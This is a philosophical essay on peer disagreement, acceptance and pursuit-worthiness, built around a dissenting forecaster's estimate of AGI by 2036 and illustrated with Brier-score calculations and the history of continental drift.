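Lougheed's other explanation uses a distinction, which he credits to Jonathan Matheson, between a belief's justification at a particular moment (synchronic) and its justification over a period (diachronic). According to Lougheed, philosophers such as Christensen have shown at most that a researcher should conciliate right now. Holding firm might still be epistemically justified over five years if it leads her to the truth by the end.

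Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes a book in which Matheson defends conciliationism and accepts that disagreement leaves many controversial beliefs unjustified, which is not the conclusion the dissenter might hope for. He has also speculated that each of the two kinds of justification may have its own verdict, with no overall epistemic verdict that combines them. Lougheed thinks there is an overall verdict and that both kinds should count equally. It is hard to see how equal weighting would work for a credence. If the evidence supports 55% today and the next five years would go best if she held 20%, the halfway point is 37.5%, which neither fits the evidence nor is the position the group supposedly needs her to hold.

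Lougheed also asks why a reason should count for less because it comes later, since "reasons are just reasons". One answer is that she doesn't have the later reasons yet and can't tell whether they will raise or lower her credence. Suppose she thinks her five-year study is as likely to find that progress stalls without more computing power as that it doesn't. Finding a stall would put her credence at 20%, and finding no stall would put it at 90%. Her credence today should then be the average of the two, 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55. If she expected the study to lower her credence on average, she should lower it now. So the prospect of learning more gives her a good reason to do the study but no reason to start at 20%.

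*Rationally Maintaining a Worldview* (Ranalli 2020) raises a similar worry in criticising an extension of Lougheed's argument to whole worldviews, such as Christian creationism and naturalism. In one example, someone keeps a false worldview for years and, because of this, attends a conference where she learns that a rival worldview is true. If future benefits justify present beliefs, then her discovery that she was wrong seems to be what made it rational for her to hold the false view. Ranalli finds this "fishy", and thinks it looks worse in a simple case. He might falsely believe that there is gold under his apartment and find out the truth only because he had believed it. The later discovery seems irrelevant to whether he should believe in the gold now.

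The dissenter's case has the same structure. Half the time, her study would show that progress doesn't stall and that she ought to be at 90%. This result would be as beneficial as the opposite one, so under an argument from future benefits, it would count in favour of her staying at 20%.

Ranalli asks how large a benefit must be to justify a belief, and whether it can justify the belief fully or only in part. He notes that some epistemic benefit is always easy to find, because even a person with a false worldview gains many true beliefs about its contents. He also notes that Lougheed claims to assume some version of evidentialism, which seems incompatible with letting future benefits justify a belief.

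Lougheed replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, discussing elitism, scepticism and diachronic epistemic reasons. The first two topics concern Ranalli's complaint that the worldview argument demands such thorough comparisons that almost nobody could rationally keep a worldview. Only the third matters for the dissenter. In his 2020 book on disagreement, Lougheed had already written that what a person ought to believe right now depends on both kinds of reason. A defence of her 20% needs that strong claim, which the gold example makes hard to accept.

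A weaker claim is more plausible. Justification over time might apply to a person's habits of changing her mind, and a habit of changing it slowly could be a good one. Suppose that each month the dissenter closes a fifth of the gap between her credence and 55%. She would be at 27% after one month, 46% after six and 53% after a year. Updating this slowly might protect her from overreacting to rumours, and would give her time to look for mistakes in the majority's reasoning.

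But the habit would not let her keep her estimate at 20% for the five years of the study. It would also make her slow to accept the study's results, whichever way they came out. If she changes her estimate slowly because rumours about AI are often wrong, she is responding to evidence about rumours. Only delay beyond what their unreliability warrants needs the benefit to the group as its justification, and at the end of each month she would know that her estimate was still too low.

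### Replies to the trade-off argument

Berker objected that gaining true beliefs about some propositions cannot justify believing another. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Jeffrey Dunn replied in 2014 by defending epistemic consequentialism, concentrating on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A reliabilist assesses the process by the beliefs it produces directly. Wanting a grant is not a reliable way to form beliefs about God, so the scientist's belief is unjustified however many discoveries the grant pays for.

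Berker gives a separate example against reliabilism, in which someone who wonders whether a number is prime always concludes that it isn't. Primes become rare among large numbers, so he is nearly always right, yet his belief that 17 is not prime hardly seems justified. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn regard the trade-off in this case as permissible. Good eyesight also produces a few false beliefs, after all, and most people would call some of those justified.

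Even if this saves reliabilism, it does not justify the dissenter's credence. A process that leaves her at 20% when her evidence supports 55% does badly on the forecasts it produces directly, and reliabilists do not count what her colleagues learn as a result. Kraay notes that Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn would classify even evidentialism as a kind of epistemic consequentialism. So a person can accept that justification is ultimately about getting to the truth without accepting that a benefit to others can justify the dissenter's credence.

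Bjørn Hallsson and Klemens Kappel offer more direct support. They observe that people are good at finding arguments for their own side and flaws in the other side's. When both sides take part, a discussion covers a wide range of reasons, the best ones survive, and the participants end up with better-supported beliefs. They call this the deliberative division of epistemic labour. They conclude that its benefits can give a participant an epistemic reason to maintain her confidence when others disagree.

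This differs from Firth's example because the firmness and the gain concern the same question. Berker thinks this makes no difference, but he needs an argument for treating the two cases alike. He could appeal to time-slice rationality, the theory that assessments of rationality should treat a person's earlier and later selves much like two different people. Someone who rejects that theory can reasonably find it less strange to accept a loss now for a later benefit to oneself than to accept a false belief about God for the sake of chemistry.

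The reason Hallsson and Kappel describe would fit a discussion better than a career. Suppose the nine meet for a day. The dissenter argues all morning as confidently as someone at 20% would, her colleagues argue just as confidently from 90%, and by evening all of them have revised their estimates in light of the arguments. If they are ready to revise, the loss of accuracy lasts only a few hours. But this would not justify her in staying at 20% afterward if the discussion produced no new argument for a late date.

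She would also have trouble staying confident once she understood where her confidence came from. If she knows that she feels sure because people tend to favour their own side, she has evidence that her confidence is a poor guide to 2036 and that she should revise her estimate. The division of labour can work well among people who don't think about it, but a participant who cites it to defend her 20% has admitted that the arguments alone do not support that number.

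### A rule for all nine

Under the most developed proposal, we assess a rule for the community rather than one person's decision to hold firm. The idea has a precedent in a dispute over whether epistemic rationality is just a matter of serving one's goals. Kelly imagined someone who doesn't want to know how a film ends but is told by a reliable friend. She should believe the friend, although doing so defeats her goal. Kraay reports a reply by Adam Leite, who suggested that rational people follow habits that serve their goals over the long run, even when a habit does them no good on a particular occasion. Trusting reliable people is such a habit. But the same habit would have the dissenter listen to eight peers, which makes it harder to use in defense of holding firm.

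Kraay adapts rule consequentialism, the moral theory on which an act is permissible if the best set of general rules would permit it. In the epistemic version, the best rules are those that would have the greatest expected epistemic value if the overwhelming majority of a community of inquiry adopted them. Kraay applies this version to acceptance rather than belief, but a defender of firm belief could borrow it.

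Rules help with what Kraay considers the strongest objection to any appeal to community benefit. To know that her firmness is likely to help, the dissenter would have to predict its effects on her colleagues, on the people they talk to, and on anyone those people influence. Lougheed treats this as a practical difficulty that does not affect his premises. Kraay replies that if nobody can reasonably believe that her firmness will help, then the third premise is true of nobody. A rule requires less foresight from each person, because the community can judge from experience whether the rule generally works. Kraay also mentions a possible presumption that people may hold firm unless there is a concrete reason to think it would do harm.

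The study of computing power gives a way to test such a rule. Suppose the evidence supports 55%, and the nine have their forecasts scored twice, today and in five years. If nobody does the study, everyone will be at 55% by then, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.2475. If someone does, everyone will be at either 20% or 90%, depending on the result. The expected penalty is 0.16 at 20% and 0.09 at 90%, for an average of 0.125. The study therefore lowers each person's expected penalty at the second scoring by 0.1225.

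This is also what each of them loses today by staying at 20% or 90% instead of moving to 55%. A rule under which all nine hold firm would break even only if it raised the chance of the study happening from 0% to 100%.

The eight would welcome such a rule, because it also lets them ignore her. If it protects her 20% from the mere fact of disagreement, it protects their 90% in the same way, and her firmness can then improve their forecasts only through arguments or findings that they are willing to hear. Lougheed's first premise might exclude some of the eight, since anyone who copied a published forecast without examining the question arguably lacks the strong evidence he requires. But they could meet that requirement by reading the forecast carefully.

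A rule that permitted only minorities to hold firm would do much better on these figures. Only the dissenter would bear the loss of 0.1225, while all nine would share the benefit, so the rule would produce a net benefit if her firmness raised the chance of the study by more than about 11 percentage points. If ninety outsiders also learned from the study, an increase of just over one percentage point would be enough.

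This justification seems too easy to obtain. With the same ninety outsiders, a credence of 0% would beat 55% if it made the study three percentage points more likely. With enough readers, the calculation will justify almost any credence, however poorly the evidence supports it, as long as holding it slightly promotes research. Kraay would require a view to meet some minimum standard before a rule could protect it, which rules out absurd views. But anyone who used that standard to exclude 0% because the evidence doesn't support it would need to explain why 20% is acceptable when the evidence supports 55%.

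Kraay also raises the problem of people who belong to more than one community. The dissenter is in a minority among the nine, but her 20% is close to what the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implies. If she belonged to both groups, a rule that protected minorities would favour 20% among the nine and 90% on the panel, and she can't hold both credences about 2036 at once.

A rule consequentialist must also compare holding firm with the alternatives. The nine could agree on 55% and ask the dissenter to do the study anyway. They would lose no accuracy today and would get the same findings, so this is the better rule wherever people will follow it. Lougheed doubts that they would, because he thinks researchers who merely accept or entertain a claim drop it sooner than those who believe it. If he is right, the best available rule might tolerate some overconfidence.

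She might follow such a rule without thinking about its purpose, just as someone can keep promises without checking each time whether doing so does good. If she later asked what the evidence supports, she would get 55%, and the rule would give her no reason to think that answer wrong. She could keep believing 20% only by not asking. She could more easily follow a rule to finish her own analysis before counting her colleagues' opinions, even while knowing what the evidence supports. Until she finished, though, her 20% would be an independent impression, and she could answer 55% if anyone asked what she thought all things considered.

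### Practical reasons for belief

Susanna Rinard holds a more radical view, on which the benefit need not be epistemic. In *No Exception for Belief*, she argues that the same kinds of reasons bear on what to believe as on what to do. On her view, Firth's scientist should believe in God if the grant matters enough. The dissenter may likewise hold 20% if doing so has the best results overall, and she needn't appeal to a range of permitted credences or a special kind of justification that applies over time.

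Rinard's view avoids the awkward restrictions in Lougheed's argument, but it also gives the dissenter more considerations to weigh. If she sincerely held 20%, a funder who trusted her would value the training programme at 80% of its full worth, even though her evidence supports only 45%. The money the funder might waste as a result is a practical reason against her staying at 20%, and it could easily outweigh what nine people would learn from her study.

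## Acceptance: reasoning from a date without believing it

The dissenting forecaster can spare the funder that waste by moving her credence in AGI by the end of 2036 to 55%, the figure her evidence supports. She can still hold firm by basing her research on the assumption that AGI won't arrive by then. Philosophers call this accepting a claim, and some think a benefit to the group can justify acceptance even if it can't justify belief.

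### Feeling and policy

L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) gives the standard account of the difference. On this account, to believe a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true, and its negation false, when considering it. To accept a claim is to have a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. People can choose their policies but not these feelings. Cohen asks, for example, whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. A juror who has seen a damning newspaper story may be unable to stop feeling that the defendant is guilty, but she can keep the story out of her reasoning about the verdict.

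According to Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, a person who believes a claim tends to say it is true when asked, draw conclusions from it, act on it and be surprised if it proves false. A person who accepts the claim tends to do the same things, perhaps with less confidence, but doesn't spontaneously feel that it is true. One of Alston's examples is the captain of an American football defence who thinks that a run up the middle is the most likely play. He isn't sure of it, but he accepts it and lines up his players accordingly. He can't accept whatever he likes, though. He couldn't accept, for example, that the quarterback will run the wrong way.

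A 45% chance is well within such limits. But the dissenter needs a narrower policy than acceptance in Alston's sense, because someone who accepted "no AGI by 2036" in that sense would tend to tell anyone who asked that AGI was not coming by then.

### Acceptance in one context

In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. In his example, which Paglieri quotes at length in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, someone planning a building project has only a range of possible costs from each contractor. To decide whether he can afford to do the whole job at once, he takes it for granted that every cost will be at the top of its range. If somebody offered him a bet on the actual total, he would reason differently, even though his beliefs about the costs would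 be the same.

Bas van Fraassen, whom Paglieri also discusses, uses "acceptance" for an attitude towards scientific theories. To accept a theory in his sense is to believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that what it says about observable things is true, and to commit oneself to a research programme that uses its concepts. A physicist can accept a theory of electrons in this way without believing that electrons exist. This doesn't help with a forecast, because anyone could observe the arrival of AGI as the expert panel defined it. Empirical adequacy covers future observations too, so the claim that there will be no AGI by 2036 is empirically adequate only if it is true, and at 45% the dissenter doesn't believe that. She can borrow van Fraassen's commitment to a research programme, but not the belief that comes with it. (Larry Laudan uses the word differently again, for the standing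 a theory earns by solving more problems than its rivals.)

Bratman's version suits her best, because it lets her adopt the premise for one piece of work and leave it there.

*Reframing Epistemic Partiality* (Soter, 2025) builds on Bratman's defence of acceptance and applies acceptance to cases where friendship seems to call for a belief that the evidence doesn't support. In one example, a teaching assistant saw Shelby staring at her inner arm during a statistics exam, and there is now a smudge of ink there. Shelby has cheated once before and lied about it. Her best friend, Mateo, thinks she probably cheated again, but he feels that as her friend he should believe she didn't. Soter argues that Mateo can keep his assessment of the evidence but stop it from guiding him. He doesn't plan around her guilt, brood on it or go back over the last time she cheated.

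Soter compares acceptance to controlling an emotion. An angry person can keep the anger out of her voice and decisions while still feeling it. Acceptance likewise takes effort as long as the belief lasts, and Mateo may slip when he is busy or drunk. Soter thinks acceptance goes deeper than acting as if Shelby were innocent, which Mateo could do in public while privately dwelling on her guilt.

A forecaster should be wary of copying all of this. Soter grants that accepting a claim for a long time may change what a person believes, because it affects what evidence she takes in and how she interprets it. After three years of assuming that AGI is far off, the dissenter may come to feel that it is. Mateo also turns his attention away from the evidence against Shelby. That may be kind, but a researcher who turned away from evidence of fast software progress would distort the credence she meant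 to leave alone. So the dissenter should keep her 55% out of the model's premises but continue reading her colleagues' papers, and revise the 55% whenever they give her reason to.

### What Jack and Jill would lose

Elgin thinks that the debate between conciliationists and steadfasters should have been about acceptance, because people can choose their premises but not their beliefs. She adds two conditions to Cohen's definition. A person must reason from the premise in earnest, which excludes claims she assumes only to refute them. Her purpose must also be cognitive, which excludes claims she adopts because they are comforting. Elgin's example is someone who can't help feeling that frogs are dangerous but accepts that they aren't, and lets her toddler wade in a frog pond.

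Jack and Jill are equally good palaeontologists with the same evidence about the Neanderthals. Jack thinks the Neanderthals simply died out, and Jill thinks they evolved into later hominids whose descendants are alive today. If both suspended acceptance, neither could use either answer as a premise. That would be manageable if it were the only open question. But experts also disagree about the Neanderthals' tools, communities, intelligence and resistance to disease, and someone who disagrees with Jack on one of these may agree with him on another. If everyone gave up every premise that some peer disputed, the field would have only what Elgin calls a "sparse and moth eaten fabric" of commitments to reason with.

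AGI forecasters also disagree about what benchmarks show, how far software can improve without more chips, and how quickly companies will adopt what the labs produce. Anyone who refused to assume anything about these questions could hardly build a model.

Relying on many doubtful premises is also a problem, because they are less likely to all be true. Suppose Jack relies on four independent, disputed claims, each with a 70% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. He can still learn a good deal by working out what they imply together, but he shouldn't expect the whole picture to be right.

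Elgin also sees a gain in letting both sides carry on. Following Philip Kitcher, she doubts that inquiry goes best when everyone draws the same conclusion. Materialists, who think the mind is wholly physical, have trouble explaining conscious experience, and dualists have trouble explaining how the mental acts on the physical. Perhaps nobody will find out whether materialism can solve its problem until materialists accept it wholeheartedly and push it to its limits. Someone who wants the truth therefore has reason to hope her opponents keep going, since they may discover their own mistake or hers.

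Elgin applies this only where the parties know enough for their opinions to be worth accepting. In her example, Bill and Beth disagree about whether Liberia's dependence on US currency weakens the dollar, but they know almost nothing about economics, so both should suspend judgment. The evidence must also be equivocal, for instance because it is sparse or delicately balanced, or because each side can solve important problems that the other cannot.

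The dissenter seems to qualify. She has built a serious model, and evidence that supports 55% is nearly as equivocal as evidence can be. If her eight colleagues had all worked independently, the evidence would support 82% and her case would be much weaker, though Elgin gives no figure at which it would fail. The dissenter goes further than Elgin's examples in that she accepts something she thinks slightly less likely than not. The person with the fear of frogs accepts what her evidence supports in spite of a feeling, and convinced materialists think that materialism is true.

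### Whether she can know that it will help

If a benefit to the group justifies her premise, she presumably needs some reason to expect that benefit. Kraay develops this objection in *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* by considering three conditions that a steadfast inquirer might have to meet.

The first condition is that she reasonably accepts that her firmness is likely, all things considered, to help the community reach its goals. No real person has that much foresight. The second requires only that her firmness be likely to help, given the evidence she could reasonably be expected to gather. Under the third, she relies on the past instead of predicting the future, and her case must be similar enough to earlier ones in which somebody's firmness helped, such as Semmelweis's campaign for hand-washing.

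Kraay suggests that Elgin could reply to each condition that meeting it would be enough to justify firmness but isn't necessary, because it is too demanding. Even the third condition would slow inquiry by sending researchers to look for precedents. They would also disagree about which precedents were relevant, and would then need a justification for standing firm about that, and so on without end.

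But a condition can be necessary even if it is hard to meet. If a doctor has no idea whether a drug will help, the difficulty of finding out may excuse her ignorance, but it doesn't give her a reason to prescribe the drug. Similarly, if the only thing in favour of the dissenter's premise is that it will benefit the group, the dissenter needs some reason to think it will.

Elgin would do better to reply that the conditions wrongly require success to be likely, when a modest chance of a large benefit can justify a small effort. In the Semmelweis case, childbed fever was killing so many women, and washing one's hands takes so few minutes, that a physician who gave the hand-washing theory one chance in ten would still have had an excellent reason to try it. He could have accepted the theory on his ward while thinking it probably false.

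The dissenter can meet a condition of this kind. She doesn't have to foresee everything her work will lead to, any more than a funder does when choosing between grants. Effects too remote to predict could as easily be good as bad, so they give her no reason to prefer one project to another. She knows that nobody else in the group is studying the computing shortage, and that a clear result would move everyone from 55% to either 20% or 90%. Accepting the premise takes time but doesn't make her less accurate, because her credence still matches the evidence. Kraay's objection succeeds against a dissenter who could say only that diversity is good for communities, because she would have much less reason to expect her own work to help.

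### Inside the model and outside it

Suppose she builds a model of AI research from 2027 to 2036 and takes "no AGI by 2036" as a premise. People still do much of the research in every year of the model. She can ask how many experiments they will want to run, how many chips the experiments need and what happens when chips run short. She can leave out the branch in which AI systems take over the research completely. That branch might take her months to work out, and it interests her colleagues more than it interests her.

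The premise also affects what she should conclude about other things inside the model. Suppose, as before, that she sees a 50% chance that progress will stall without more computing power, and puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20% if it stalls and 90% if it doesn't. Of the 45% chance that 2036 ends without AGI, 40 points come from the case in which progress stalls (0.5 × 0.80) and 5 from the case in which it doesn't (0.5 × 0.10). Once she takes the absence of AGI for granted, the chance of a stall is 40 ÷ 45, or about 89%, though outside the model it is still 50%.

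She could easily forget that she got the 89% by assuming AGI doesn't arrive by 2036. If she then told her colleagues that a stall was 89% likely, and that AGI was therefore unlikely by 2036, she would be arguing in a circle. She can properly report that *if* 2036 ends without AGI, a shortage of computing power will probably be the reason. To show there is a shortage, she needs measurements that don't depend on that assumption, such as how fast research teams advance when their computing power stays fixed.

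Her bets should ignore the premise. Suppose someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if 2036 ends without AGI. Leaving interest aside, the ticket is worth $45 to her on her real credence. If she reasoned from the model's premise, she would gladly pay $90 for it, an expected loss of $45.

When planning her savings, she might even accept the opposite premise. AGI could end her salary, and running out of money would be far worse than having saved too much. Like Bratman's builder, she might plan for the expensive case and assume that her job will end before 2036. She would then reason from "no AGI" in her research and from "AGI" in her financial planning, while her credence stayed at 55%. This isn't inconsistent, because neither premise expresses what she thinks will happen. Elgin's definition also keeps the research premise out of her financial decisions, since it covers action only where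 a person's interests are cognitive.

### Premises and probabilities

A premise is either in the model or not, unlike a forecast, which is a distribution. Some philosophers think that probabilities make acceptance unnecessary. *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003) describes this as the Bayesian view of science and quotes Richard Jeffrey, who held that the proper role of scientists is to provide society with probabilities for hypotheses. On this view, the dissenter should use her 45% probability throughout the model and average over both outcomes.

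That is the right way to reach a final answer. If a funder asks what the training programme is worth, she should say 45% of its full value. But someone has to work out what happens in each outcome before anyone can average them. *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* argues that acceptance can simplify a person's reasoning and that credences don't. Ten open yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, and provisionally settling seven of the questions leaves eight. AGI forecasters can partly get round this problem by using a computer to sample thousands of combinations quickly. But someone has to write the model it samples from, and the dissenter fixes her premise so that she can write one part of that model in detail.

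She could also accept a probability as her premise, such as her independent impression that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. AGI would then arrive early in 20% of her simulation runs instead of 55%. This is often more useful to a forecaster than a flat "no AGI" premise, because it lets her compare the two outcomes. In these simulations the training programme keeps 80% of its value, and a reader could mistake that for her considered opinion, so she would have to label the results carefully.

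Kraay points out that acceptance comes in degrees, because a person can be more or less willing to use a premise. This willingness is distinct from her credence in the premise. The dissenter might be completely willing to use "no AGI by 2036" in one project and unwilling to use it anywhere else. If news about chip production cut her credence in it from 45% to 30%, she could still finish the project using that premise if the results were still worth having.

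### Weak belief or mere supposition

In the dissenter's case, acceptance is easy to tell apart from belief, although critics suspect that acceptance is just something more familiar, such as weak belief. Philosophers disagree about how the two are related. Sanders (2019), in *Commitments of Rationality*, notes that Robert Stalnaker treats belief as one kind of acceptance, while Keith Lehrer seems to treat acceptance as a kind of belief. On the threshold view, which Sanders describes, a person believes whatever she gives a credence above some level, such as 0.5. By that standard the dissenter believes that AGI *will* arrive by 2036, the opposite of her premise. She can also drop the premise on the day the project ends, without having learned anything new about AGI.

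Paglieri argues that Bratman's examples need no special attitude. The builder believes that very high costs are possible and badly wants to avoid financial trouble, which is enough to explain his caution. The same explanation could fit the dissenter, who believes that 2036 may well end without AGI and wants to know how research would go if it did. Paglieri would keep the word "acceptance" for conditional dispositions, such as a readiness to act on a claim when certain circumstances hold. He may be right about the psychology, but the dissenter needs only a readiness to assume "no AGI" whenever she is working on the model, and a benefit to the group can still be her reason for adopting it.

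The charge that she is merely supposing has more force. According to Alston, to accept a claim is to regard it as true, whereas one can adopt a working hypothesis for a limited purpose without taking a stand on its truth. By this standard the dissenter has only a working hypothesis. Bratman denies that acceptance in a context is mere supposition or pretence, and there is at least a practical difference. Someone who supposes for a minute that AGI won't arrive, to see what follows, commits herself to nothing. The dissenter will spend years on her premise and will use it to decide what data to collect and perhaps whom to hire. A critic could call this a long supposition, and the group would get the same study either way. Whether someone only entertaining the idea would give the group equally good arguments depends on how groups respond to dissent.

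## Pursuit: when an improbable timeline deserves work

The dissenting forecaster can reason from "no AGI by 2036" without believing it, but she could do the same with many other premises, so she needs a reason to spend five years on this one. Philosophers of science say that people pursue a theory when they make it more precise, draw out its consequences and test them. A theory is pursuit-worthy if it deserves this effort, and a theory that is probably false can still deserve it.

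### Laudan's two contexts

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished two contexts in which scientists choose between competing theories: acceptance, where they choose which theory to treat as if it were true, and pursuit, where they choose which to work on. Šešelja explains in *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach* that this distinction made sense of behaviour that had looked irrational. Scientists often start developing a theory long before it is as good as the established one, and in times of upheaval some have worked in two traditions that contradict each other. Galileo's early physics could solve far fewer important problems than Aristotle's, so nobody should have worked on it if the only sensible choice were the theory with the best record.

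Laudan thought that later scientists took Galileo seriously because his system had quickly solved problems that its rivals could not. John Dalton's early atomic theory was promising in the same way. It faced serious anomalies and had solved far fewer problems than the dominant chemistry, but unlike its rival it predicted that substances combine in fixed ratios. Laudan's resulting criterion is that it is always rational to pursue a research tradition that is progressing faster than its rivals, even if it has solved fewer problems.

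Laudan and Cohen mean different things by "acceptance." The dissenter accepts the late date in Cohen's sense whenever she uses it as a premise in her model. To accept it in Laudan's sense, she would have to judge that it deserved to be treated as true, but she gives it only a 45% probability. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, notes that Elgin's notion of acceptance, which resembles Cohen's, is in some ways closer to pursuit-worthiness than to Laudan's acceptance. But acceptance still differs from pursuit, since someone can use a premise for an afternoon without developing it, or spend years testing a theory without ever reasoning from it.

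The rate-of-progress criterion doesn't help minority views much. Only one tradition at a time can be progressing fastest, as Šešelja points out, though several may deserve work. Laudan offered the criterion as a sufficient condition, so it doesn't rule out slower traditions, but it gives no reason to choose them.

Progress also depends on how many people are working. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. After a productive first decade, it stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, when most physicists were working on other things, and then revived. Anyone who required rapid progress would have advised physicists to drop it during the stagnation. The dissenter is in a similar position. If her eight colleagues settle eight open questions about their model in a year and she settles two about hers, their model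 progresses four times as fast, although she settles twice as many questions as the average colleague.

### Whose goals count

Whether a theory is worth pursuing also depends on who would pursue it and what they want. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer argue that Y's pursuit of X is rational exactly when it helps to achieve a set of goals Z. X may be a theory, a technology or a possible phenomenon such as extraterrestrial life. Y may be one scientist or a community, and Z may include practical goals as well as knowledge.

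A study of whether AI research stalls without more computing power can be a good project for the group of nine and a bad one for each of its members. The group wants more accurate forecasts and a well-developed alternative in case the favoured model fails. The dissenter's goals include her income and career, so she may reasonably decline five years of work that could end in a dull result, especially if she thinks AGI might put her out of a job before she finishes. The reverse can happen too, when a ninth version of a popular model gets its author hired but adds almost nothing to what the group knows.

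Šešelja and colleagues distinguish a research directive, which is about what a particular person should work on, from an evaluative stance, which is about whether work on a theory would be good for the field. A forecaster can think the computing study would be good for the field without intending to do it herself.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, argued that science needs rational people to disagree, because otherwise everyone would pursue the same theory and nobody would develop the others. Šešelja and colleagues reply that scientists can agree that several theories are worth pursuing and then each work on a different one. Similarly, all nine forecasters could hold 55%, agree that both sides' models need work, and divide that work among themselves. Their research would be varied without anyone, including the dissenter, holding a credence that her evidence doesn't support.

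A limited budget can also change which projects deserve funding. Suppose a funder could spend its whole budget on either the most promising project or the next two together. The funder may learn more from the pair, so a project can deserve funding as part of a package even if it wouldn't be the best choice for a single grant.

### Weighing gain against cost

Duerr and Fischer treat pursuit as an investment under uncertainty. A project's expected epistemic gain depends on how valuable its possible results are and how likely it is to produce them. The researcher weighs this gain against the resources the project requires. She can ask whether the project is worth doing at all, or whether it is a better use of her effort than the alternatives.

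A project's chance of producing something valuable can differ from the chance that the theory behind it is true. Before physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected experiments at the Large Hadron Collider to be highly informative whether they found the particle or ruled it out. The dissenter's study is similar, since either result would substantially change the group's views.

Its value still depends on the chance of a stall, *q*. Suppose as before that AGI by 2036 has a 20% chance if progress stalls and a 90% chance if it doesn't. A conclusive study would then lower each person's expected Brier penalty by *q*(1 − *q*) × 0.7², where 0.7 is the gap between the two forecasts. With *q* at one half, the reduction is the 0.1225 calculated earlier. If all eight colleagues had judged independently and the evidence supported 82%, *q* would be about one in nine and the reduction 0.048.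 That is about 40% of the original value, even though the theory is very probably false. At a 1% chance of a stall, only 4% would remain. So a timeline can be improbable and still deserve work, though usually very little if it is extremely improbable.

Few real projects allow such a calculation, and Duerr and Fischer don't ask for one. They estimate an idea's benefits from its prospects of leading to theories with recognised virtues, such as accuracy, explanatory power and simplicity. Informed and impartial evaluators weigh these virtues against one another by judgment, and may reasonably disagree.

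Duerr and Fischer count an idea as taking less effort to pursue if it is simple, familiar and well connected to existing work. That is sensible, but it tends to favour the majority. The eight already have data, software and colleagues who understand their assumptions, while the dissenter has to build most of that herself. An evaluator who counted this effort but forgot how little anyone knows about her side of the question would nearly always tell her to join the others.

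### Continental drift

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass, then broken apart and drifted to their present positions. Geologists already had two other theories. Permanentists thought the continents and oceans had been in place since early in the earth's history. Contractionists thought the earth was shrinking as it cooled, and that sections of its crust had collapsed to become ocean floor.

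Wegener could explain why rock sequences matched on facing coasts and why similar animals appeared on both sides of an ocean, including earthworms, which could hardly have crossed the Atlantic by swimming. Permanentists had no good explanation. Contractionists thought that land bridges had once joined the continents and then sunk. But gravity measurements suggested that the continents were made of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a bridge of continental rock couldn't have sunk through it.

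The great weakness of Wegener's theory of continental drift was that he didn't know what moved the continents. He suggested two real forces, but the historian Homer Le Grand writes that drift needed one nearly a million times stronger. Philosophers and historians generally agree that geologists were right not to accept the theory at that point.

Šešelja, in a chapter written with Erik Weber, argues that geologists should still have thought continental drift worth pursuing. It explained important things that its rivals explained badly or not at all, using one central hypothesis that fitted what geologists knew about how the crust floats. Its supporters could also see how to work on its problems, for example by looking for stronger forces and investigating whether rock that seems rigid in an earthquake might flow over millions of years.

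They could also test it. The American geologist Frederick Wright realised that if the continents had once been joined, the rocks of eastern South America should match those of South Africa in detail. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution of Washington sponsored Alexander du Toit, a leading expert on South African geology, to go and compare them. Du Toit found that some formations had more in common with their counterparts across the ocean than with much nearer ones on their own continent. He concluded that the two coasts had once been no more than 400 to 800 kilometres apart.

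In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested a better mechanism, in which heat from radioactive materials drives slow currents beneath the crust that carry the continents along. He called this a working hypothesis "of unusual promise" and listed the calculations it still needed.

Holmes and many other supporters were recommending further work on drift, not belief in it. Some opponents rejected even that, and as late as 1944 Bailey Willis called drift a fairy tale in the title of an article. Wegener may have made matters worse by presenting drift as fundamentally correct and the evidence as proof. The historian Naomi Oreskes argues that American geologists reacted badly to this because they expected researchers to compare several working hypotheses. A dissenter who wants colleagues to take her project seriously may do better to claim less for it.

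By Laudan's criterion, continental drift would have lost its best claim to attention shortly before it succeeded. The historian Rachel Laudan thought that the theory made no progress or even regressed between 1930 and 1955. Šešelja disputes this for the 1930s but agrees that little happened in the 1940s, partly because of the war. Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties*, write that little more than half a century ago only a few scientists considered drift worthy of attention, even as a working hypothesis. The theory won general acceptance in the 1960s, after new evidence from the sea floor and a better account of how continents move.

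Drift is a favorable example because its supporters turned out to be broadly right, but we can't judge what geologists should have done in the 1920s by what they learned in the 1960s. Du Toit's trip was still worth making given what people knew in 1923. If the rocks hadn't matched, Wegener would have lost one of his best arguments, and geologists would have found that out for the price of an expedition.

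### Disagreeing about what to work on

Lichtenstein claims that scientists who seem to disagree about which theory is currently best often disagree more directly about which to pursue. The later history of continental drift is one of three cases used to support this claim. In the early 1960s Harry Hess proposed that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, and separately Lawrence Morley, inferred that the rock on either side of a ridge should carry stripes of alternating magnetism. Researchers at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Laboratory resisted the idea, partly because some samples from near the Mid-Atlantic Ridge seemed much too old.

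Lichtenstein thinks everyone could have agreed that these samples were a serious problem. The Lamont researchers wanted a model to account for their data from the start, while Hess was willing to wait and suspected that some of the dates were wrong. He was right about at least one, for a piece of basalt that was first dated at about 30 million years and that retesting showed to be 3 million years old.

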